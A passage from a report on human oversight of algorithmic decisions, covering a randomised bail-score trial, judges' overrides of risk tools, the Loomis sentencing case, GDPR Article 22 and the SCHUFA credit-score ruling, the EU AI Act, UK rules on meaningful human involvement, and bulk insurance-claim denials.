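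*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) reports interim results from a randomised trial there, covering 1,891 first arrests. The judge saw the PSA at randomly selected hearings, but the researchers calculated its recommendation for every case. The table uses counts from the 2024 preprint by Ben-Michael and colleagues.

| | Judge without the PSA | Judge with the PSA |
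|---|---|---|
| Cases | 943 | 948 |
| PSA recommended cash bail | 344 | 335 |
| Judge imposed cash bail in those cases | 149 (43%) | 173 (52%) |
| PSA recommended a signature bond | 599 | 613 |
| Judge granted a signature bond in those cases | 510 (85%) | 543 (89%) |
| Total cash bail decisions by the judge | 238 (25%) | 243 (26%) |

Seeing the PSA brought the judge's decisions somewhat closer to its recommendations, but the judge still departed from them in about a quarter of cases. The total amount of cash bail hardly changed.

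Random assignment lets the researchers compare errors even though some outcomes are hidden. The two groups should contain about the same share of people who would stay out of trouble on a signature bond. Suppose each group has 900 people, and 500 in the first get a signature bond and stay out of trouble, but only 490 in the second do. The second group must then contain about ten more people who got cash bail needlessly. The researchers can work this out without knowing who those people are or how many people in either group got cash bail needlessly.

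By this method, the PSA did not significantly change the judge's overall error rate or the rate of either kind of error (needless cash bail, or a signature bond followed by a new offence). An earlier analysis, *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), also found little overall effect, with tentative signs that the PSA made decisions more lenient for women and stricter for men whom it rated as risky.

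No group in the trial had its bail set by the PSA alone, so the researchers could only calculate a range for how it would have performed. In the cases decided without the PSA, the judge granted signature bonds to 195 people for whom the PSA recommended cash bail, and we can see how they behaved. Following the PSA would have imposed cash bail on all of them, needlessly for everyone who stayed out of trouble. It would also have spared 89 people the cash bail that the judge imposed. Nobody knows how many of those 89 would have offended, but the PSA could have avoided at most 89 needless decisions. It would therefore have led to more needless cash bail than the judge's decisions did if more than 89 of the 195, or 46%, stayed out of trouble.

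In the full analysis, the PSA alone would have led to substantially more needless cash bail than the judge alone, while the number of new offences after a signature bond did not differ significantly. The judge is clearly preferable if needless cash bail is at least 1.78 times as bad as a signature bond followed by a new offence, which corresponds to a decision threshold of 64% for the probability of a new offence. At the lower ratios the researchers tried, neither was clearly better.

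They also gave the same facts to Llama 3, an open language model, which was harsher than the judge too. This is weak evidence about today's much stronger models, but it shows that replacing an old formula with a language model does not automatically improve decisions. All these results are provisional, because the researchers present them mainly to illustrate their method. The outcome also doesn't exactly match whether someone was free or in jail, since some people pay their bail and others stay in jail for other reasons.

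### Judges who override an algorithm

Simulations had predicted much larger gains. According to *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026), Kleinberg and colleagues estimated in 2017 that machine learning could cut crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or cut jailing by up to 41.9% without increasing crime. In practice, judges can override the algorithm, so a court needs to know whether their overrides add useful information or only errors.

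Angelova and colleagues examined 37,855 cases from 2016 to 2020 in a large mid-Atlantic city that had developed and tested a risk tool on its own defendants. The tool recommended detention in about 16% of these cases. Judges overrode 12% of its recommendations to release and 54% of those to detain. The law there required judges to consider only the risk that a defendant would miss court or commit a new offence, so it is reasonable to assess their decisions on predictive accuracy alone.

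Judges also differ in how many people they are willing to release, and this preference isn't a prediction error. The researchers therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. For a judge who released 85% of defendants, they asked how much misconduct would have occurred if the court had instead released the 85% with the lowest risk scores.

The court assigned judges to cases more or less at random, so the defendants whom lenient judges released could provide information about those whom stricter judges detained. Suppose that, among defendants with scores below a certain level, judges who release 80% see misconduct in 13% of those they release, while judges who release 90% see it in 15%. Extending this trend to a release rate of 100% gives an estimate of 17% for the whole group. This assumes that the trend continues among the last few defendants, whom almost no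 judge releases. Several other ways of extending the trend gave similar results.

On average, judges' overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points at the same release rate, an increase of about 15%. About 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm, and nearly 70% made overrides no better than random ones. The remaining 10%, or about six judges, did better. The journal version by Angelova and colleagues reports the same 90% and 10% shares.

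The better judges overrode the algorithm about as often as the others, and for defendants who looked similar on paper. The two groups also had similar years of experience and political affiliations, but the better judges were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. The difference seems to lie in how judges used facts that the algorithm lacked. In a survey, the better judges gave more importance to mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, while the others gave more importance to demographic factors such as race. In one example that *Man and machine* (2026) takes from the case reports, weaker judges were more likely to jail defendants with an out-of-state address, although this was a poor predictor of misconduct. They were also more likely to detain low-risk defendants after hearing an unrelated case in which someone on release had been arrested for a serious violent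 crime.

A court would find it hard to let only the best judges override the tool. The study can estimate how many good judges there are, but its estimates for individual judges are generally too imprecise to identify them. A court could more easily train judges in which facts are worth considering, or require a relevant reason for each override and check the results later.

Much of the difference between these findings and the Dane County trial, where the judge did better than the PSA, may come from what the researchers compared. In Dane County, the PSA recommended cash bail for 36% of defendants and the judge imposed it on about 25%, so harsh recommendations could produce many needless bail decisions even if the scores ranked defendants well. Angelova and colleagues removed differences in harshness and compared only the rankings. The places and the tools also differed. Before relying on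 a score, a court should therefore test both how well it ranks people and whether the cutoff for a harsh recommendation suits the court's priorities.

*Triage Score* (2026), a later paper by the Dane County team, deals with hidden outcomes in another way. It uses data from a related trial to evaluate and improve the PSA. The researchers had all the information available to the judges, so they could compare defendants who looked alike to the judge but received different decisions. This works only if nothing outside that information, such as a defendant's manner in court, influenced both the decision and the researchers' estimate of risk.

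Judges' incentives also affect how they use a score. Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, compared cases in which judges did and did not receive an explicit recommendation. In borderline cases, lenient recommendations increased lenient bail decisions by 30–40%. Albright suggests that a recommendation reduces the consequences of a mistake for the judge, who can share the blame with the tool. But according to *Ghosting the Machine* (2023), judges in Kentucky rejected lenient recommendations more often for Black defendants than for similar white defendants, which increased racial disparities.

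More public scrutiny does not seem to solve the problem. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges facing re-election followed recommendations to detain high-risk defendants much more often just before the vote and soon returned to their usual rate, while misconduct rates hardly changed. The judges may have been protecting themselves from criticism over a release that went wrong, since opponents cannot see when a detention was needless.

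### How scores change the weight given to risk

A score can improve someone's estimate of risk but also unintentionally change how much risk they will accept. Suppose a judge would detain defendants only if their risk of misconduct is above 50%. If a good score corrects the judge's estimate for one defendant from 35% to 45%, the judge should still release that person. But if seeing a risk score makes the judge more worried about risk in general, the threshold might fall to 40%, and the same defendant would go to jail.

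In *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts*, Green and Chen (2020) tested how risk assessments affect decisions by asking 2,140 members of the public to make simulated choices about pretrial release or government home improvement loans. The researchers compared decisions at the same level of perceived risk, which let them separate a change in participants' risk estimates from a change in how much risk participants would accept.

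The scores made predictions more accurate, but they also changed how participants weighed risk when making decisions. In the bail task, decisions became more sensitive to increases in perceived risk, which increased the racial disparity in detention by 1.9%. In the loan task, participants became more cautious at every level of risk, which reduced government aid by 8.3%. GovTech reports that participants did not seem to realise their thinking had shifted.

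An earlier experiment, *Disparate Interactions* by Green and Chen, looked mainly at how people use the scores to predict. According to *Man and machine*, participants who saw an algorithm's advice predicted better than those who did not, but still worse than the algorithm. Advice reduced false positives for both Black and white defendants, but its effect on high-risk defendants differed by race.

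The participants in the later experiment were not making real decisions about anyone's freedom, and judges might respond differently. The Dane County results give only partial support. The judge did not impose more cash bail overall after seeing the PSA, but decisions followed its recommendations more closely in both directions. The judge may have given more weight to risk, or the PSA may only have changed the judge's estimates of it. To tell which, a trial would have to record judges' own risk estimates as well as their decisions.

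### A court's limit on the weight of a score

Wisconsin prosecutors accused Eric Loomis of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied involvement in the shooting and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, attempting to flee an officer and driving a vehicle without the owner's consent. The sentencing judge received a report with scores from COMPAS, a commercial risk tool, which rated Loomis high risk on all three scales. The judge ruled out probation because of the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history and the risk scores. The sentences totalled eleven years, six of them in confinement.

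Loomis argued that the use of COMPAS violated due process. The formula was secret, so a defendant could not check its accuracy. It also drew on data about groups, which Loomis saw as incompatible with an individual sentence, and took gender into account. Writing for the state's supreme court, Justice Bradley (2016), in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis*, rejected the challenge but limited how judges may use such scores. A score may help a judge decide whether to divert a low-risk offender from prison, whether an offender can safely live under supervision in the community, and on what conditions. It may not determine the sentence. The report to the judge must also carry four warnings:

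- The company has used its trade secrets to avoid disclosing how COMPAS weighs factors and calculates scores.
- COMPAS compares defendants with a national sample, and nobody has yet completed a validation study for Wisconsin.
- Some studies have raised questions about whether it disproportionately rates minority offenders as high risk.
- Risk tools need constant monitoring and adjustment as populations change.

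In *State v. Eric L. Loomis*, Chief Justice Roggensack wrote separately to stress that a court may "consider" a score but may not "rely on" it. Justice Abrahamson, also writing separately, wanted judges to record a meaningful process of reasoning when they consider a score.

The court wanted the warnings to help judges give a score the right weight. To do that, a judge needs to know how often the tool is wrong in Wisconsin, and for whom. The warnings give reasons for doubt but no error rates, so two careful judges could discount the same score by very different amounts. The warnings also do not show which scores are wrong. In Vicente and Matute's experiments, general warnings like these had mixed effects on how often people followed bad advice.

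The court also told judges to remember that COMPAS identifies groups of high-risk offenders, not particular high-risk individuals. This is a useful reminder that a high score doesn't prove someone will offend. But every estimate of a person's risk, including a judge's own, comes from experience with other people, so the important question is whether the judge knows something relevant about this defendant that the tool left out.

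The rule that a score may not be "determinative" is hard to apply. If it means that a score may not be the only reason for a sentence, judges can comply by naming other reasons. The court seems to have understood it this way, since it accepted the sentence on the ground that other independent factors supported it. If it means that the score may not change the result, judges cannot give it any weight, because even a minor factor will decide some close cases.

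In the Dane County trial, when the PSA recommended cash bail, the judge imposed it in 43% of cases without seeing the recommendation and in 52% after seeing it. Seeing the PSA therefore led to cash bail instead of a signature bond for a net of roughly eight or nine of every 100 such defendants, although the judge was always free to ignore it. Nobody can tell from a single case whether that defendant was one of them. The judge in Loomis's case said the sentence would have been the same without COMPAS, but had already seen the scores and could not check.

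Permitted and forbidden uses are also hard to separate. According to the sentencing report, scores were not intended to determine whether an offender goes to prison. Yet the court allows judges to use them in deciding whether an offender can live safely in the community, and one judged unable to do so will likely go to prison. ProPublica's *State High Court Rules On Crime Predictor* quotes the law professor Christopher Slobogin, who expected that a high score would still make a minimum sentence much less likely, all else being equal.

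Even a judge who discounts the score correctly may be influenced in the way Green and Chen describe. All four warnings cover the tool's accuracy, fairness and upkeep, but not the possibility that seeing a score makes risk seem more important to the judge than other aims of sentencing, such as rehabilitation or a punishment that fits the crime.

The court's main safeguard is therefore the judge's discretion. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) points out that Indiana's supreme court relied on the same safeguard when it approved risk scores in sentencing. Angelova and colleagues' study of overrides gives reason to doubt that discretion usually corrects a tool's predictions. It is weaker evidence about sentencing as a whole, where judges must pursue several aims and may be right to depart from the score even if the prediction is accurate. The Loomis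 rule does protect a defendant from a sentence based only on a score, and written reasons give an appeal court something to examine.

The warnings would be more useful if they included local test results, such as how many of every 100 Wisconsin offenders with a given score went on to reoffend, with separate figures for different groups. Courts could also have judges write down a provisional sentence before they see the score and record any later change. This would show when a score had altered a sentence. However, judges who expected the comparison might stick to their first decision, so the record would probably understate the score's usual influence.

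## Laws that require a person to decide

In the Loomis case, Wisconsin's supreme court told judges not to let a risk score determine a sentence, but gave them no way to check whether it had. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) later faced a similar question about credit scores, and its answer depends on how lenders use them.

### A credit score that counts as a decision

SCHUFA, a German company, sells lenders a score for how likely someone is to repay a loan. It assigns each person to a group with similar characteristics and assumes the person will behave as the group has. A lender refused a loan to a woman, called OQ in the court papers, after SCHUFA sent it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to give her the data it held on her and to erase some that she said was incorrect.

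SCHUFA told OQ her score and outlined its methods, but refused to disclose which factors it used and how much each counted, citing trade secrecy. It also said that it only supplied information and that its clients made the decisions. Hesse's data protection commissioner rejected her complaint, so OQ appealed to a court in Wiesbaden, which asked the CJEU whether producing the score was itself an automated decision.

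Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the CJEU read this as a prohibition in principle, which applies even if the person never invokes it. Such a decision is allowed only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. Even then, the person must be able to obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

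Article 22 applies only if there is a decision, it is solely automated, and it has a legal or similarly significant effect. The court understood "decision" broadly enough to include a calculated probability. The second condition was met because a computer had produced the score. For the third, the court relied on the Wiesbaden court's finding that a bank almost always refuses the loan when the score is too low. If a lender "draws strongly" on a score in this way, producing the score is itself an automated decision.

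Having a loan officer at the bank doesn't take the score outside Article 22. SCHUFA argued that the bank, a separate business, made the final decision. The court looked instead at the earlier calculation of the score, which involved no person, and treated the bank's behaviour only as evidence of how much that calculation mattered.

The judges also wanted to close a gap in legal protection. People subject to an automated decision can demand "meaningful information about the logic involved". If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, OQ could not have demanded that information from SCHUFA, and the bank could not have supplied it, because a lender generally doesn't know how the score works.

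### Weight as a legal test

Verfassungsblog (2023) points out that the outcome depends on a factual finding about how lenders use the score. Suppose two lenders buy the same score, with the same error rate. One refuses 98 of every 100 applicants who score below a certain level, and the other refuses 60. The score is almost certainly a decision under Article 22 for the first lender's customers, but this is doubtful for the second lender's. The court gave no percentage at which reliance becomes strong.

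The refusal rate is also an imperfect measure of how much weight the score carries. The first lender might have refused 95 of those 100 applicants anyway because of their incomes and debts. If so, the score changed only three outcomes. Measuring its effect requires comparing decisions made with and without the score, as in Dane County. A lender could do this by having officers decide a random sample of applications before they see the score. The CJEU did not ask for such a comparison, and a lender whose officers would reach the same answers without the score might still appear to rely strongly on it.

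Reliability affects the test only indirectly. A more accurate score deserves more weight, but giving it more weight makes Article 22 more likely to apply, and a low error rate is not one of the three exceptions. This makes some sense, because when lenders almost always follow a score, its errors reach applicants uncorrected. The court did consider reliability at a later stage. A national law that authorises automated decisions must require appropriate statistical methods and measures to minimise errors, as well as a right to human intervention. In this report's terms, such a law must require model validation and offer output validation to anyone who asks.

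A score supplier's legal duties depend on how its clients behave. The supplier can require lenders by contract to consider other information, but this won't help if loan officers keep refusing nearly everyone with a low score.

The largest penalty so far for automated decisions under Article 22 is a fine against Uber. According to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, Uber's software suspended drivers for suspected fraud or low customer ratings, and permanently deactivated those whose ratings stayed low. The case began with complaints from 171 French drivers and covered incidents between 2018 and 2022. The Dutch regulator handled it because Uber has its European headquarters in the Netherlands. It found that the decisions were fully automated, with no human reviewer whose role could be disputed, and that Uber had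 not told drivers enough about them.

Uber has appealed. Newsbeast's *Ολλανδία* reports that the company denies ever automating permanent deactivations and considers the fine disproportionate because only 126 drivers across Europe lost their accounts over low ratings in 2021. Nairametrics' *Uber hit with $966 million fine over automated driver suspensions* (2026) adds that Uber ended the fraud suspensions in 2021 and the ratings-based deactivations in 2022. The appeal may therefore depend partly on whether a person really decided the permanent deactivations. If the regulator's account stands, Uber broke the law by leaving the decision to software, regardless of how many suspended drivers had cheated.

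### What the AI Act expects of an overseer

Article 22 restricts decisions made without a person, but contains little about how to make a person's involvement effective. The EU's AI Act of 2024 goes further for "high-risk" systems. These include stand-alone systems for uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and safety components of regulated products such as medical devices.

Article 14 requires suppliers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseer must be able to:

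- understand the system's capacities and limitations and monitor it for signs of malfunction
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt the system with a stop button or a similar procedure.

Article 26 requires organisations that use the systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. The organisations must also monitor the systems and, if they have reason to think one presents a risk, suspend its use and inform the supplier.

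The Act requires oversight measures to be commensurate with the system's risks, its autonomy and the context of use. It defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity, which is close to p·L, the expected loss without review. On this reading, a supplier could justify lighter oversight by showing that its system rarely errs, which Article 22 of the GDPR doesn't allow.

On automation bias, Article 14 requires only that the supplier enable overseers to remain aware of the tendency, and a warning on the screen might be enough. In the experiments on reviewers, such warnings had mixed results. The article does not require anyone to measure the catch rate. The Act does require suppliers to state the system's accuracy in its instructions. If they break the figures down finely enough, overseers could concentrate on the cases where the system does worst.

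The strictest rule applies to remote biometric identification, such as software that compares faces in a crowd with a watchlist. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. Suppose each person catches 60% of false matches. If their mistakes are independent, the two together catch 84%. But some false matches look so much like the wanted person that no reviewer catches them. If these make up a quarter of all false matches, and each reviewer catches 80% of the rest, each reviewer still catches 60% overall, but the two together catch only 72%.

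Requiring both people to agree also loses some correct matches. If each wrongly rejects 10% of them, the pair rejects up to 19%. That is reasonable if stopping an innocent person is much worse than missing a wanted one. The legislators nevertheless allowed exemptions in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum where the two-person rule is disproportionate under EU or national law, even though a false match in any of these fields can deprive someone of their liberty.

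None of these duties is in force yet for high-risk systems. They were due to apply from August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and to 2 August 2028 for those in regulated products. The reasons given in its preamble are late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities. According to the preamble, a supplier that has lawfully sold one unit of a system before the cut-off date may also keep selling the same model without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design doesn't change significantly. This saves suppliers from having to rebuild existing products, but a system's accuracy can change even if its design doesn't, as EuroSCORE's worsening calibration showed.

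The same regulation softened a duty on training. Organisations must now take measures to support their staff's "AI literacy", but need not guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level. The separate requirement to appoint competent overseers for high-risk systems remains, but does not yet apply. Until it does, Article 22 is the main EU-wide rule on whether a person must take part in decisions such as refusing a loan.

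### The UK's "meaningful human involvement"

The UK kept the GDPR when it left the EU but has since changed the rules on automated decisions. According to Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, Articles 22A to 22D replaced Article 22 on 5 February 2026 and do not apply to earlier decisions. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, called this a change "from a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards", as quoted by Inside Privacy.

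The difference is largest for private companies. Mills & Reeve's *€825m Fine For Uber Shines Spotlight On Automated Decision Making* (2026) explains that a company in the UK can now justify an automated decision by its legitimate interests, which a company in the EU cannot do. The UK company must tell people about the decision and give them a way to contest it, including review by a human. Tighter conditions still apply to decisions based on sensitive data, such as health or ethnic origin. The law firm cautions that Uber's treatment of its drivers might also have been illegal in the UK.

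Under the new law, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. The ICO explains what this means in *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026) (ADM is automated decision-making). The person should review the decision when the review can still affect the outcome, be able to influence that outcome, have the discretion and authority to change it, be trained to understand the system's logic and limitations, and consider the data behind the decision.

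The person must do this before each decision takes effect. Designing the system or entering the data doesn't count. Spot checks are not enough, because the unchecked decisions have had no human involvement. Organisations should also keep a record of what the person did. In one of the ICO's examples, a clocking-in system flags an employee as repeatedly late, and an HR manager reviews the data before deciding whether to issue a warning. This counts as meaningful involvement. It would not count if a bank set credit limits automatically and had a person look at them only when a customer objected.

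This conflicts with selective review, which can reduce losses more than checking every output does. The ICO would treat the unchecked outputs as automated decisions if they had significant effects. A UK organisation can still use selective review, but must provide the safeguards for the unreviewed decisions, including each person's right to have their own case reviewed. An EU organisation must also show that one of the three exceptions applies.

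Meaningful involvement is already a legal requirement, but the five criteria are the ICO's provisional reading of it. They come from a consultation draft of 31 March 2026, and *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026) states that the ICO will withdraw its previous guidance only once it has finalised the new version. Mondaq's *The UK ICO's New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code* reported in August that the consultation had closed on 29 May and that the ICO expected to publish the final text in the summer. On 13 November, the ICO's report *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still described its guidance on automated decisions as forthcoming. A statutory code, which courts will have to take into account, is not expected to take effect until 2027.

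Some of that interpretation predates the new law. In an earlier post on human review, the ICO said that reviewers should weigh up and interpret a recommendation and should not "routinely" apply it. A reviewer who follows nearly every output may be suspected of not reviewing at all. As with SCHUFA's clients, though, frequent agreement could also mean the system is usually right. The record of each review is more informative if it shows which facts the reviewer looked at, especially any the system did not have.

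Employers seem to be poor judges of whether they meet the standard. According to Chambers, the ICO spoke with 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026 for its report *Recruitment rewired*. The ICO concluded that many employers who automate parts of their recruitment are "likely relying on solely automated decisions". DLA Piper (2026) puts the finding more strongly, saying that most employers thought their tools only supported decisions when in practice the tools were making them. The ICO's more cautious wording is safer to rely on, and 30 employers are too few to estimate how common the problem is nationally. The ICO (2026) also refers to evidence of inconsistent practice in a draft impact assessment that accompanies the guidance.

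Suppose software ranks 1,000 applications and a recruiter reads the top 50 carefully before inviting ten people to interview. The recruiter makes real decisions about those 50 and may feel in full control of the process, but the software alone rejected the other 950. Reading those for three minutes each would take almost 48 hours. The recruiter never sees a good candidate whom the software ranked 400th, so this arrangement cannot reveal the software's most harmful errors. Reading a random sample of the 950 would reveal some of them, but the rejections nobody read would still not be human decisions.

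### Insurance denials signed in bulk

Doctors at some US health insurers have signed denials too quickly to have read the claims. ProPublica's 2023 investigation *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* described PxDx, a system that compares the procedure on a claim with a list of diagnoses for which the insurer accepts that procedure. It passes mismatches to a company doctor, who can reject them in batches. Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

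At that rate, the doctors spent about 100 hours on all 300,000 claims. Five minutes per claim would have taken 25,000 hours, or about 75 doctors working full-time for the two months. In Lijo's model of checking, if finding an error takes five minutes on average, a 1.2-second check catches 0.4% of errors. Cigna replied that the software speeds up payment for routine tests and procedures, and that the reviews take place after treatment, so they do not deny anyone care. Patients can still have to pay for the treatment themselves if a claim is denied.

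PxDx applies fixed rules and needs no advanced AI. The failure was in the doctors' review. A much better model would have reduced the harm from their signatures, but it would not have corrected that failure.

Patients have challenged such practices mainly by citing what their insurers promised. The plaintiffs in *Kisting-Leung v. Cigna* argue that their plans assigned decisions about medical necessity to a medical director. In March 2025 a federal court in California allowed part of the case to continue because it found it plausible that letting an algorithm make these decisions conflicted with the plans' wording.

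*Estate of Lokken v. UnitedHealth*, in a federal court in Minnesota, concerns nH Predict, a tool that estimates how long patients will need care after leaving hospital. The families allege that the insurer used the estimates in place of doctors' judgement. UnitedHealth denies that the tool makes coverage decisions. In February 2025 the judge dismissed most of the claims but allowed the claims for breach of contract and breach of good faith to proceed. The insurer's documents had said that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions. The ruling does not establish that UnitedHealth did what the families allege.

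The Lokken complaint alleges that patients win more than 90% of appeals, but that only about 0.2% of policyholders appeal. The first figure isn't the tool's error rate, though people sometimes cite it as one, because patients with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal. Out of 100,000 denials, the alleged figures would mean about 200 appeals and 180 reversals, and the other 99,800 denials might nearly all be right or nearly all be wrong. This resembles the selective labels problem in bail records, except that an insurer could easily solve it by having independent doctors reassess a random sample of the denials that nobody appealed.

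Several states have responded with laws about who may deny care. Arizona's HB 2175, passed in 2025 and in force since July 2026, requires a medical director to individually review each denial based on medical necessity. The director must exercise independent medical judgement and may not rely solely on recommendations "from any other source", which includes colleagues as well as software. California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, lets only a licensed physician or other competent health professional decide that care isn't medically necessary, and the decision must take account of the patient's own history and circumstances. Under Texas's SB 815, the firms and insurers' units that review medical necessity may not use an automated system to make such a denial "wholly or partly".

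The three laws differ in how much weight a denial can give to the software's output. In Arizona, the output may influence the director but may not be the only basis for the denial. California's law specifies what else the clinician has to consider, so an auditor can check whether the clinician opened the patient's record. The Texas law appears to allow the output no weight in a denial, a rule that would be hard to enforce if a doctor sees the software's conclusion before reaching their own.

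None of these laws sets a minimum review time or requires the insurer to measure how often its doctors catch errors. In Arizona, a director who spends ten seconds on each case and honestly agrees with the software might claim to have complied. A minimum time would stop the worst practices, but in the experiment with emissions figures, people spent no longer on the figures they judged correctly than on those they misjudged. Comparing directors' decisions with a blind second review would be a better test of independent judgement.

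The statutes require a clinician for a denial but let insurers approve claims automatically, which makes sense if wrongly denying treatment usually does more harm than wrongly paying for it. This is a form of selective review in which human involvement depends on whether the system recommends approval or denial, rather than on its confidence. Such laws leave out many Americans, however, because federal law largely prevents states from regulating health plans that employers fund themselves.

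### What the person is there to do

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Ben Green surveyed 41 policies and concluded that requiring human oversight can do harm. Green found that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight these policies expect. He argues that requiring ineffective oversight makes flawed systems look acceptable and lets agencies and suppliers blame front-line workers when something goes wrong.

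Green would reverse the burden of proof. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to justify why it is appropriate for the decision and provide evidence that people can oversee it as proposed. The public could then examine the justification and evidence, and the agency could go ahead only with democratic approval. US bank and drug regulators already ask for testing in proportion to risk, but Green's proposal would also require testing the reviewers.

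The evidence on reviewers supports much of the first objection, but Allegheny County's call workers and the better bail judges are exceptions. Whether oversight works therefore has to be checked in each setting, which is a good reason to demand the evidence Green wants. The 1.2-second denials illustrate the second objection, because a doctor's name on each letter made the process look like medical judgement.

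If an agency must meet a high standard of proof before adopting an algorithm but none for continuing without it, it may keep a worse process. The officials whom the algorithm would assist have usually never had to prove their own accuracy. A fairer test would compare the officials alone, the algorithm alone and both together, as researchers attempted in Dane County. A small agency may be unable to afford such a trial and would then have to rely on results from elsewhere, which may not hold in its own setting.

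In *Humans in the Loop* (2023), Crootof, Kaminski and Price think that lawmakers often add a person without deciding what the person is for. They warn against assuming that a human and a machine together will combine the strengths of both. They distinguish nine roles, from correcting errors to protecting jobs in the profession, and argue that the law should regulate the person and the machine as one system. The table shows what four of the roles would require in practice.

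| Role | What the person needs | How an organisation could test it |
|---|---|---|
| Correct errors | Source material, knowledge and time | Measure the catch rate and the wrong override rate |
| Respect the dignity of the person affected | Contact with that person and power to change the result | Check how often, and how soon, objections lead to a new decision |
| Take responsibility | Authority to refuse the output or stop the system | Check who could have prevented a harmful decision |
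| Slow the process down | A limit on the number of cases | Compare the actual pace with that limit |

The roles can conflict. A blind second reader who never meets the applicant may be best at catching errors but cannot give the applicant a hearing. Someone senior enough to take responsibility may be too busy to read the file. If a statute requires "human review" without stating its purpose, an organisation can give the reviewer whichever role is cheapest, which is usually to take the blame if the decision is wrong.

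Defenders of a right to a human decision often appeal to dignity and contestability, which do not depend on the catch rate. Kaminski and Urban argue in *The Right to Contest AI* (2021) that people need an individual right to challenge automated decisions, and that regulating systems in general is no substitute. A credit score that treats OQ as a member of a group may predict her behaviour better than any banker could, but she can still claim that the lender owes her reasons and must listen if its facts are wrong. Green's public approval procedure would not give her those reasons or that hearing, because the public would approve the system years before it refused her a loan.

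This defence justifies less than many oversight laws require. A right to be heard doesn't require a person to check every output before it takes effect, and most people whose loan is approved don't want to contest the decision. A hearing afterwards can be enough if the organisation can correct mistakes quickly and people know they can ask for one. It is not enough when the delay itself causes harm, as when an Uber driver loses income during a suspension or a patient goes without care while an appeal is pending. Decisions like these need a person to check them first, or at least a rule that nothing changes until the person affected has had a chance to respond.

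Relying on people to object can also leave most errors uncorrected. Suppose 5% of 10,000 automatic refusals are wrong, and one in ten of the people wrongly refused contests the decision. Even if all of those challenges succeed, 450 of the 500 errors remain. These may fall disproportionately on people with less time, money or confidence, who are likely to be among those who don't object. Contestability therefore has to be combined with audits of uncontested decisions, and the errors those audits find should be corrected.

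### Reviewing general-purpose AI at speed

According to an argument from 2026, legally required human review becomes incoherent when a general-purpose AI system works at speed. A credit score has one purpose, and a lender can tell its staff what kinds of mistakes to expect. A general-purpose system may search files, write letters and update records within a minute, and may make different kinds of mistakes in each task. On this view, trying to understand every step defeats the purpose of using the system, but a person who doesn't try cannot understand its limitations in the way Article 14 expects, and is hardly deciding anything.

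The argument is convincing against any rule that a person must approve each output. But Article 22 and its UK successors apply only to decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. If a system takes 400 steps to prepare a benefit decision, the claimant needs a person to take part in the decision, not in every step. A caseworker can spend 20 minutes on that decision even if the system prepared it in one minute.

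Organisations can also choose in advance which actions a system may take alone. In October 2026 the ICO asked for evidence about AI agents, systems that carry out tasks and use other software with little supervision. Legal 500's *AI Agents And UK Data Protection Law* (2026) reports that the regulator wants the level of autonomy to be a "deliberate" choice, with approval thresholds in proportion to what an agent could do with personal data. An agent might read a customer's file freely but need approval before it closes their account. The ICO doesn't accept checking the results later as sufficient. According to Hunton's *UK ICO Publishes Report on Data Protection Expectations for AI-Enabled Online Advertising*, the ICO's advertising report says that organisations should know at which stages a person can intervene, and that some human involvement does not necessarily take a decision outside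 the rules.

A further reply is that if nobody can review a significant decision as fast as the system makes it, the organisation should slow the system down or not use it for that decision. Incoherence would then be a reason to limit use of the technology rather than to drop the requirement. This reply is strong where delay does little harm, as with most loan applications, but weaker for fraud checks on card payments, where the bank has to act within seconds and can restore the customer's access later. In those cases, tested reliability and a fast way to reach a person protect customers better than a reviewer in name only.

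These replies do not solve the problem of incomplete summaries. The caseworker who spends 20 minutes on the benefit decision may be reading a summary that the system generated from documents it selected. If the summary omits the letter explaining the claimant's missed appointment, the caseworker can follow every procedure and still never learn of it. The reasoning in the SCHUFA judgment might extend to such a summary, because it is also produced automatically and may largely determine the result. But SCHUFA concerned the probability that someone would repay a loan, and the CJEU has not ruled on a summary. An agency can reduce the risk by giving caseworkers the original file and regularly checking a sample of summaries for omissions.

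## US rules for bank models and for AI evidence on drugs

Laws that require a human decision rarely specify how reliable a system has to be before anyone uses it. US bank regulators and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medicines, address that question in two non-binding schemes. They want an organisation to work out how much damage a wrong output could do and then test the model accordingly. Under both schemes the organisation starts by rating each model itself, whereas the EU AI Act sets its risk categories in law.

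### How bank regulators rate a model

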